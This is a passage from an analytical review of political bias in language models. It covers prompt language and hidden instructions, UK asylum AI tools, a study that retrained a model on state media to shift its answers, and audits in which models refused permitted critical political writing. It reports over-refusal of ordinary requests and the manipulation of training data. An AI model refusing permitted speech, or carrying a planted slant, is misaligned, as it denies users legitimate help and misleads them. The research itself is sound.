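The average gap between English and Chinese is 0.54 points, or about 0.45 without GPT-3.5, the oldest of the models. The choice of model matters more, since Claude and Llama 4 Maverick differ by 1.4 points in English.

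Faulty translation may explain part of the language effect. In the English hurricane scenario, the storm leaves much of the country without power, meaning electricity, but the Chinese version printed in the paper uses *quanli*, which means political power. A reader might well accept stricter emergency measures in a country that has lost its government. Samway and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals, but this check would miss the mistake because *quanli* translates back to "power". A fairer test would use translations by people who speak both languages.

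Instructions had a much larger effect than language. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 points between the two instructions, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B was among the most protective of rights by default, with an average of 2.27, but came close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. Few researchers would write such a prompt by accident, but a company or government that builds a chatbot can include one without users seeing it.

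The models accepted severe restrictions most readily after a natural disaster, less readily during civil unrest and least readily in normal times. They also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Neither result is an error in itself. International law allows governments to restrict some rights in an emergency, though never to torture anyone, and people disagree about which restrictions are acceptable. Four graduate students who rated 20 of the English scenarios gave average ratings ranging from 2.1 to 3.6, and any two of them chose the same rating only 21 per cent of the time.

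Samway and colleagues report that none of the eleven models differed significantly from these students when choosing a number, but nine did when writing a paragraph. They conclude that models which seem well calibrated in a simple test may behave differently in realistic use. The figures give this conclusion only limited support. On average, the models were 0.22 points more accepting than the students when choosing a number and only slightly more so, at 0.29 points, when writing a paragraph. GPT-3.5's gap was smaller in its written answers (0.30 against 0.34), yet only that gap was statistically significant. The written answers probably gave more precise averages because each model wrote five per scenario. Some models did change a good deal, though. Claude went from slightly more accepting than the students to 0.6 points less accepting.

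The study measures whether a model rates a restriction as justified, which is a different task from grading how much abuse a report describes. A coder can think a curfew is reasonable and still record that police beat people while enforcing it. A model given the PTS levels might be far more consistent than it was here. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same country report and codebook in English and in a careful Chinese translation, and counting how often the assigned level changed.

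### Language models in UK asylum decisions

Officials who decide asylum claims need to know what happens to people in the countries claimants have fled, and in the United Kingdom they can now ask a language model. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 2024 pilots of two tools. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises passages from the government's own notes on conditions in each country. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Both tools use GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), an investigation by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the government to suspend both tools.

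The search tool's task is closer to rating a country from documents, but there is less evidence about its accuracy. In the pilot, it saved officials an average of 37 minutes per case. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 79 per cent were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately, and 5 per cent (two people) were not. The evaluation reports no check of the answers against the notes. An official who had not read the relevant note would struggle to notice if the tool left out a paragraph.

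All asylum decision-makers had access to the search tool by July 2025. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes its effectiveness and reliability as "varied" but gives no error rates. Of the 138 decision-makers who gave a view in the inspectorate's survey that summer, about 52 per cent said the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15 per cent said they were not. These answers also cover tools other than the search tool. Tuckett found that some staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. In April 2026 the government said that experts were still testing the search tool. By August the experts had stopped testing it, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

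In the pilot, specialists read every interview summary before officials could use it, and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, six of the 26 officials who answered a survey (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. In the four months after the tool went into general use in April 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them (22 per cent). Of 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, 30 failed a second review, which is 15 per cent of the original sample.

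The two checks used different criteria, so their results do not establish that the tool got worse. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's definition of a failure after the rollout. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that criterion alone does not fail it. The pilot removed summaries with missing information, so the later check was more lenient on this point. The sample is also small, roughly 0.3 per cent of the cases that the Open Rights Group estimates officials handled in that period.

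Human decisions are often flawed too. Tuckett calculated that only 54 per cent of the asylum decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, and that 6 per cent were probably wrong. In both pilots, the share of satisfactory decisions was similar with and without the tools. But the pilots were too small to rule out harm to particular groups of claimants, and the evaluation does not report how many decisions its reviewers sampled.

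The government's main safeguard is that a person makes every decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) states that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth points out a tension between this rule and the tool's main benefit, which is saving time. In the pilot, officials with a summary spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of about a third. The summary may have helped them find their way around the document faster, but they probably also spent less time reading it.

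## Experiments on training data: how state-controlled media changes a model's answers

Comparing a model's ratings with an expert index can reveal a gap but not its cause. Researchers can look for the cause by changing a model's training data and checking whether its answers change. The sociologist Hannah Waight, the political scientist Eddie Yang and five colleagues did this in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Only one of the article's six studies is an experiment on training. The other five look for signs of the same effect in open training data and in commercial models, whose training data is secret.

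### State-coordinated text in training data

China's Publicity Department scripts some news articles, and the same phrasing then spreads through newspapers, apps and reposts. For the first study, Waight and colleagues gathered scripted articles and articles from the Communist Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. They then searched for matching five-word sequences in CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

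The overall share is small, but it reached 24 per cent among documents that mention Chinese leaders or institutions. A model learns what to write about Xi Jinping largely from such documents. Some of them may quote official text to criticise it, so the figures measure how widely official wording has spread, not how much of the text is favourable.

Developers could not remove most of this text by blocking official websites. Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. Counting by website therefore gives a much lower total. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media sites supply 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in another open collection, FineWeb-2.

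State media makes up more of the web in some smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian ones. In Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, 7.7 per cent of pages come from public media, but these outlets are editorially independent, so a high share doesn't always mean censorship. State media of all kinds supplies under 1 per cent of English pages, but the share of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. A newspaper may have good commercial reasons for keeping its articles out of training data, but the effect on the mix of text resembles that of censorship.

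The second study tested whether commercial models had learned the state's phrases. Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of each of 1,000 phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 phrases from general Chinese web text. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the article's companion website, explains that a completion did not have to be exact, but that a model would rarely come close enough without having seen the phrase. The result is good evidence that the models had trained on text containing the state phrases, but it does not show that this text affected their answers about China.

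### Adding state media to a model's training

In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model with downloadable weights. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they chose it because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They trained separate copies further on scripted news, other state-controlled news and general web text from CulturaX, then asked the resulting models about China's leaders, institutions and politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and picked the more favourable one. If it picked a retrained model's answers 50 per cent of the time, that would mean no difference from the original.

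After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in almost 80 per cent of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, with power concentrated in the central government. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is not an autocratic country" and that its socialist system is a form of democracy. That is close to the largest possible change on a scale from autocracy to democracy, but it is a single example after ten times as many articles. Many of the changes behind the 80 per cent figure may be much smaller.

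The design supports a causal conclusion because the researchers chose the additional text themselves. However, state scripting accounts for only part of the difference between 80 and 50 per cent. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, also on the companion website, shows that all three sets of documents made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general text. The gap between scripted news and general text is a better estimate of what scripting adds, but it may understate the state's whole influence, since the general text includes some state-coordinated documents and lacks criticism that censors have removed.

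The experiment shows that state media can make a model's answers more favourable, but not how much it has changed the answers of ChatGPT and other widely used chatbots. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. The experiment added its scripted articles late in training and in concentrated form, whereas a commercial developer mixes such text with billions of other documents. Llama 2 13B is also small and old, and later tuning on human preferences could strengthen or weaken the effect in a commercial model.

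The extra training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese. The effect was weaker in English than in Chinese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth and fifth studies tested this prediction. Waight and colleagues wrote 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions, such as whether Mao Zedong was a good leader, and asked each in both languages. Nine people then compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, according to *State Media Influences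 LLM Responses*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. Waight and colleagues found no meaningful difference between this figure and chance. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-3.5 was just more polite in Chinese, because its answers about other countries should then have been more favourable too.

Language models judged most of the other comparisons. GPT-4o judged the GPT models, and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The GPT-3.5 figure is close to the human raters' 75.3 per cent, so the judges probably did not create the pattern. But human agreement on one model does not show that the judges were equally accurate on the others.

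The researchers also took 822 political questions that users had sent to ChatGPT in Chinese and translated them into English, because their own questions might have exaggerated the gap. The Chinese-language answer won nearly 75 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap was clearly smaller than on the researchers' own questions, but still substantial.

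These comparisons show that changing the language changes the answer, but they can't isolate the effect of state media because Chinese and English also differ in other ways. Translation may alter a question, and developers may tune a model differently in each language.

Switzerland is a useful contrast because it has four national languages and a largely free press. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4's answers about China differ between Chinese and English, but it gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes, so changing the language doesn't always change its political answers. A yes-or-no vote would hide small shifts in tone, however. Mistral's model was consistent on only 50 per cent of the votes. It answered yes to 17 per cent of the proposals in German and to 82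 per cent of those it answered in Romansh, where it refused 42 per cent of the questions. Censorship is unlikely to explain that difference. Romansh has few speakers and little text online, so the model may handle it badly.

### Press freedom and language in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the language comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their main language's speakers. This rule makes it easier to connect a language with one government's media policy, but it excludes countries whose main language is English, Spanish or Arabic. Waight and colleagues asked roughly 135 questions per country and used RSF's index to measure press freedom.

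For countries with less press freedom, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75 per cent of the time for countries in RSF's "very serious" band, compared with 54 per cent for countries in the "good" band.

This pattern is consistent with state media influence, but countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in other ways. Many are poorer and have less text online, so a model may understand their languages less well and give bland, polite answers. Researchers could check this by comparing languages that have similar amounts of training text but are spoken in countries with different levels of press freedom. English is not a neutral reference point either, since a gap can arise because the local-language answer is too generous, the English one is too harsh,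 or both.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) also found that language matters, but its results complicate the explanation. Eleven models wrote passages for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and the study measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 per cent, and language mattered most on the topic of democracy. However, the wording of the request accounted for 88 per cent of all variation, and language for only about 7 per cent. The differences between languages matched cultural values and broad groupings of civilisations no better than chance would predict. The study did not compare these differences with press freedom.

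Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so a researcher couldn't remove it by subtracting a fixed number from every Chinese-language rating. Ratings of elections might need a different correction from ratings of the courts.

### Newer models, and one that is favourable in both languages

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the end developers had retired most of the models in the article. The researchers repeated the comparisons on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, according to *Model Audit* on the companion website. The pattern across countries also reappeared. These results make it unlikely that the original findings were specific to older models. But the same team used the same kinds of questions, so any flaw in the questions would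 affect both sets of results.

The method changed in two ways. A panel of six language models judged the Chinese–English comparisons, which reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. The researchers also excluded questions that a model refused to answer in one or both languages, which removed 22.5 per cent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original study, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so a difference in refusals could look like a difference in favourability. The new figures avoid this problem but cover only the questions that each model answered in both languages.

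DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers about China were already strongly favourable, describing the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", so its Chinese answers won only 59 per cent of comparisons with them. Checking a model's consistency across languages would not reveal a bias that is present in all of them, so *Cross-Model Audit* compares models with each other in the same language. DeepSeek's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times those of the average model, which means that it would win roughly 98 per cent of comparisons with an average model (40/41).

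Training data alone may not explain DeepSeek's answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes China's requirement that developers restrict politically sensitive content, which a company can meet by tuning a model after its main training. A developer's location also affects which text it collects, so the effects of training data and later tuning are hard to separate. In the press freedom study, Loaiza and colleagues found that Gemini and Falcon were biased against China, unlike the two Chinese models, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the text available to them all. Chinese models also differ from one another. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

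State media can also affect an answer through web search, without entering the training data. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined which of a country's news outlets AI search systems cited. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of these citations when users asked in the country's own language and 6.0 per cent when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. An AI system can cite an outlet without endorsing it, but in tests of four older models, including GPT-4o, Li and colleagues found that giving models a country's state media articles moved their answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims.

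### What this means for a country's score

None of the six studies asked a model for a numerical rating, and the share of comparisons that an answer wins does not reveal how many points a rating would move. Suppose that a model's ratings in each language vary randomly around an average, with a standard deviation of *s* points. If the average is *d* points higher in one language, a rating in that language will be the higher of the two with probability

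P = *F*(*d*/(*s*√2)),

where *F* is again the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a value. The table shows the shift that different win rates would imply.

| Share of comparisons won | Shift if *s* is 5 points | Shift if *s* is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 17.9 |
| 88% | 8.3 | 24.9 |

An 80 per cent win rate could therefore mean a shift of 6 points or 18, depending on how consistent the ratings are. Even 6 points can move a country into a different RSF band. If a model rated Corvenia's press freedom at 37 in English and 43 in Corvenian, the country would be in the "very serious" band in English and the "difficult" band in Corvenian. The average of 40 would not necessarily be closer to the truth than either score. A researcher who reports a model's rating should at least state the language of the prompt.

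A government can improve its country's score by censoring criticism, without publishing any praise. Suppose that 100 articles discuss a government and 50 are critical. If censors delete 40 of the critical ones, 10 of the remaining 60 are critical, and the share falls from 50 to 17 per cent. A model that learned from the remaining articles would probably describe the government more favourably. The training experiment did not test this directly, because Waight and colleagues added state media rather than removing criticism. Their finding that general Chinese text also made answers more favourable is consistent with this effect.

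Missing criticism is harder to correct in training data than propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian-language text by website and topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. Filtering can keep one-sided articles out of the training data, but it cannot supply the articles that Russian journalists were afraid to write. For those subjects, the model has to rely on text in other languages or from Russians abroad.

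### Comparison with the self-criticism hypothesis

Loaiza and colleagues hypothesize that models rate free countries lower because those countries criticize themselves. The mechanism would be similar, since a country's score would again depend partly on how much criticism gets published. But their hypothesis is mainly about free countries, whereas Waight and colleagues' argument is about unfree ones, so either could be true without the other.

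| Possible observation | Supports an effect of state control? | Supports the self-criticism hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing critical articles from training data raises the scores of free and unfree countries | Yes | Yes |
| Unfree countries get better answers in their own language than in English, while free countries get similar answers in both | Yes | No |
| Free countries get worse answers in their own language than in English | No | Yes |
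| Countries whose languages have little text get better answers in them, regardless of press freedom | No | No |

The results for the 37 countries are closest to the second row. For countries with a free press, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones and were only sometimes slightly less favourable. If criticism in the Norwegian press lowered Norway's ratings, for example, one might expect Norwegian answers to be clearly harsher than English ones. The small difference is therefore evidence against the self-criticism hypothesis, but it is weak. English-language media may repeat the same criticism, which would lower the ratings in both languages. The questions were also about governments, leaders and institutions in general, whereas Loaiza and colleagues asked specifically about press freedom. And the United States and the United Kingdom, whose self-criticism is mostly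 in English, were not among the 37 countries.

An experiment could test both hypotheses by removing training text instead of adding it. Researchers would train several copies of a small model on the same documents, except that the first copy's data would omit critical articles about one free country and the second's would omit critical articles about one unfree country. The third copy's data would omit the same number of uncritical articles, to measure the effect of losing information by itself. All the copies would then answer RSF's questions in English and in both local languages. If only the unfree country's score rose when its critical articles were missing, censorship would be the better-supported explanation. If the free country's score also rose by several points, that would be the first direct evidence for the self-criticism hypothesis.

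## Audits of what chatbots say about governments and leaders

In an audit, researchers put matched requests about different countries to a language model that is already in use and compare the answers. For example, a researcher might ask a model five times for a protest flyer criticising King Charles and five times for one criticising the King of Thailand. If the model writes every flyer about Charles and none about the Thai king, it has treated two similar requests unequally.

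An audit doesn't need expert scores, so it can cover behaviour that no index measures. It can't show why a difference arises, because the researchers did not control the model's training. It also can't show whether a rating is accurate. Equal treatment is a sensible standard for writing flyers but not for rating countries, since a model that gave Norway and North Korea the same press freedom score would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

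### Requests to criticise ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a March 2026 audit of ten models from six companies. The Board is a group of experts that makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms. A trust set up by Meta funds the Board, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but the Board states that Meta had no role in the research.

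The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. Two of its seven prompts asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal. The Board ran each request five times and collected 13,524 usable responses across all seven prompts.

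On average, the models refused 14 per cent of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models. These are the eight for which the Board's text gives separate figures:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
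| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google developed both Gemini models, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for the others, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 to 27. The size of the effect is uncertain because the audit compared only ten places, although it collected thousands of responses.

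Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5 per cent of those about the other four permissive places. Taiwan's laws cannot explain this. The models may refuse more often when a subject causes diplomatic disputes, which could also account for some of the refusals about China.

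### The reasons in the refusals

Many refusals cited local law or danger to the user. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, replied that it could not criticise the King of Thailand or violate the laws against insulting him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer about Turkey's President Erdoğan, once stating that the rule applied to any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

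The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without describing what led to the refusal.

The Board's main worry is that models extend the effects of repressive speech laws to free countries. Its example is people in Brisbane who get less help making flyers for a demonstration against events in China. But the Board's flyer prompt placed the protest in the country being criticised, where carrying such a flyer could get someone arrested. Some refusals may therefore come from training to keep users safe. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. Repeating the request with the protest in Brisbane would test the Board's concern more fairly.

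The Board does not claim to know the cause. Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

The results also don't apply directly to the apps that most people use. The Board sent English prompts from Australia to the underlying models, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off. A chatbot app adds its own instructions and filters, so it might refuse more or less often. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) nevertheless presents the results as what happens when someone asks the Claude chatbot for a pamphlet.

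The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, and publish a policy for requests that conflict with human rights law. The Board also wants companies to look for harm to human rights at every stage of development, and to tell the businesses and governments that build on their models about the risks. When a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced an answer, it wants companies to tell users and name the restriction.

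That last recommendation would help anyone who uses a model as an assessor, because they could tell whether a refusal came from a law or from a lack of information. It would be hard to carry out, though, because the company may not know why its model refuses if the model learned to do so from its training data.

### Opinions about the same governments

In three of its prompts, the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The models refused 41 per cent of these requests for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones.

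The Oversight Board coded the second result as a favourable answer, but it does not necessarily show approval of repressive governments. Someone can think a government is terrible and still advise a friend not to march against it. The models' reasons mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 answers against protesting in restrictive places (57 per cent), compared with 18 of 145 in permissive places (12 per cent), though these reasons are no more reliable than the explanations for refusals.

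The question about doing a good job is the closest to a rating. The Board found no significant difference between restrictive and permissive governments on this question, but the estimate is so imprecise that it supports almost no conclusion. The odds of a favourable answer about a restrictive government could have been anywhere from a tenth to six and a half times the odds for a permissive one.

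Some models also gave nearly the same opinion whichever country they were asked about. Only 2 per cent of Grok 4 Fast's answers about China were favourable, but the figure for Chile was the same, so the low figure for China is weak evidence of a judgement on its political system. By contrast, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China were favourable.

### Models and their home countries

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Grok, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral in March 2025 to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They distinguish absolute bias, measured by comparing one model's ratings of different leaders, from relative bias, measured by comparing different models' ratings of the same leader.

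DeepSeek showed a relative bias towards Xi Jinping, rating him significantly higher than the other three models did. But it consistently rated France's President Macron higher than Xi, and it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among the countries and regions in the survey, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. The home-country bias in Loaiza and colleagues' press freedom scores was also relative.

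*Artificial Authority* (Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, 2025) reports a strong association between models' political values and the political culture of the country that developed them. There are exceptions. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), models were given unlabelled American and Soviet accounts of disputes between the two countries, and the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American account 64 per cent of the time.

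Chang and colleagues also tested whether favourability makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods. They instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold an opinion of a leader, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then asked how far the models agreed with misleading statements, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. Chang and colleagues conclude that a simple favourability test can indicate how readily a model will agree with misinformation. But the experiment shows only that the models acted consistently with an opinion they had been told to hold. A model that rates Putin highly by default might still reject the claim about bears.

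### Democratic values, world leaders and role models

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of eight models, run in English and Mandarin in May 2025. The first was the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. Its 30 statements include the claim that people divide into the weak and the strong. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6, so an average below 3.5 means that a model mostly rejected them.

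The second test adapted 39 questions from opinion polls to the leaders of 197 countries. The questions covered general approval, handling of the economy, whether the leader inspires fear and whether the leader gets things done. The average answer, called the FavScore, ranges from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). The table shows the difference between the average FavScores of democratic and authoritarian leaders.

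| Model | F-scale, English | F-scale, Mandarin | FavScore gap, English | FavScore gap, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.89 | 2.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.03 | 2.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Ministral-8B | 2.04 | 2.98 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 2.83 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.59 | 3.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.65 | 2.90 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 2.73 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
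| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.79 | 3.86 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Every model rejected authoritarian values in English and preferred democratic leaders in both languages. But the preference is weak, with an average gap in English of 0.17 FavScore points, about a quarter of the 0.67 points between adjacent answers on the four-point scale. Many of the questions have little to do with democracy, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against reading the score as a measure of how democratic a country is.

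A model's values are also a poor predictor of its view of leaders. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick are at opposite ends of the F-scale, yet both preferred democratic leaders by 0.15. A model's F-scale score also depends on its instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that Grok 4 scored 1.97 with no special instructions and 3.83 with a "conspiracy theorist" persona that Grok's developer had written.

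In the third test, models were asked who is a role model for each of 222 nationalities. In English, political figures made up 38 per cent of the names, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, classified 36 per cent of those figures as authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. In Mandarin, the shares were 45 and 42 per cent respectively. The models may have interpreted "role model" as "famous leader", because authoritarian figures became less common when the prompt defined the term as someone who benefits society. Countries that have rarely had a democratic government also have few democratic leaders to name.

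### Swapping the countries

Xi Jinping and King Charles differ in many ways besides their countries' speech laws, so comparing answers about them cannot isolate the effect of the country. Swapping the names while keeping the facts fixed comes closer to doing so. Salnikov and colleagues tried this with 109 historical events. When they attached the wrong country's name to each account of the US–China disputes, Llama 4 Maverick judged both accounts incorrect 76 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent with the right names. The increase may not reflect bias, since an American account labelled "China" really is mislabelled.

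*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by inventing events set in the future. In one version of a scenario, one country's forces commit a war crime against another in a town with a made-up name. In the other version, the countries swap roles and everything else stays the same. Seven models with downloadable weights answered 5,600 such pairs of prompts, which asked them to classify the act legally, rate its severity or defend one side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair for differences such as loaded wording or blame, and gave the pair a total score from 0 (no difference) to 15.

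Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also used fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as controls. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. Hiding the country names from Claude, in case it had its own biases, hardly changed the scores.

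Most of Qwen's excess came from pairs in which it dismissed the scenario as false for only one of the countries. It did this in 22 per cent of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension. Excluding pairs with a rejected premise lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its 2.85 on the controls. Such rejections can be fair, since an attack by Taiwan on China is less plausible than the reverse. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. Refusing both makes a model look even-handed, even though a model that refused everything would be useless as an assessor.

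Ratings should be accurate rather than even-handed. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) define bias as the difference between how a model portrays a country and the country's actual record. They had four models vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 failed draft resolutions, then compared the results with the real votes. When voting as the United States, all four models were more supportive of the resolutions than the country had been.

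In a second test, Choi and colleagues falsely told the models that resolutions the Council had adopted had been vetoed, and asked which country had cast the veto. GPT-4o mini named the United States about 394 times per run and Russia about 240 times. It therefore made the United States look too obstructive in this test, after making it look too cooperative in the first.

Their definition is also only as good as the record it relies on. Voting records are a good standard for simulated votes, but Choi and colleagues also used votes on failed resolutions to rank the five countries on human rights, which put China first and the United States last. A model that ranked China lower would count as biased against it, even if the model correctly described how China treats its own citizens.

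### What the behaviours mean for an assessor

A model can endorse democratic values, refuse to criticise an autocrat and still judge the autocracy harshly. In the Oversight Board's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, but only one of its 31 yes-or-no opinions about China's leaders and institutions was favourable. An earlier Claude model had the lowest score in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study on the F-scale, which measures authoritarian attitudes. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi, but it said no every time it answered the question about support for a restrictive government.

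An assessor should therefore not reject a model's rating of China just because the model won't write a flyer, or trust the rating because the model endorses free elections. A favourable view of leaders is more relevant because it might carry over into questions about how they govern, but the results for GPT-4o don't fit that pattern. Weidmann and colleagues found that a slightly earlier version rated less democratic countries more harshly than V-Dem's experts did. GPT-4o's average FavScore for authoritarian leaders in English was −0.03, which is almost neutral and would have made its ratings of authoritarian countries too lenient if it had carried over.

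Unequal answers when the countries in a scenario are swapped are a more direct warning sign. A model that assigns more blame to one country than another for the same act may also grade the same abuse differently in two human rights reports. An assessor can test for this by swapping the country names in a few reports before using the model on the rest.

### Refusals as missing data

Unlike a refusal to write a flyer, a refusal to answer a rating question leaves a gap in the data. If a model answers questions about Saudi Arabia's broadcasting licences but refuses those about criticism of the royal family, the average of its answers may be too high.

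Suppose that a model refuses a share *r* of the questions about a country, and that its other answers average *m* on a scale from 0 to 100. If it had answered everything, its average would lie between

(1 − *r*)*m* and (1 − *r*)*m* + 100*r*.

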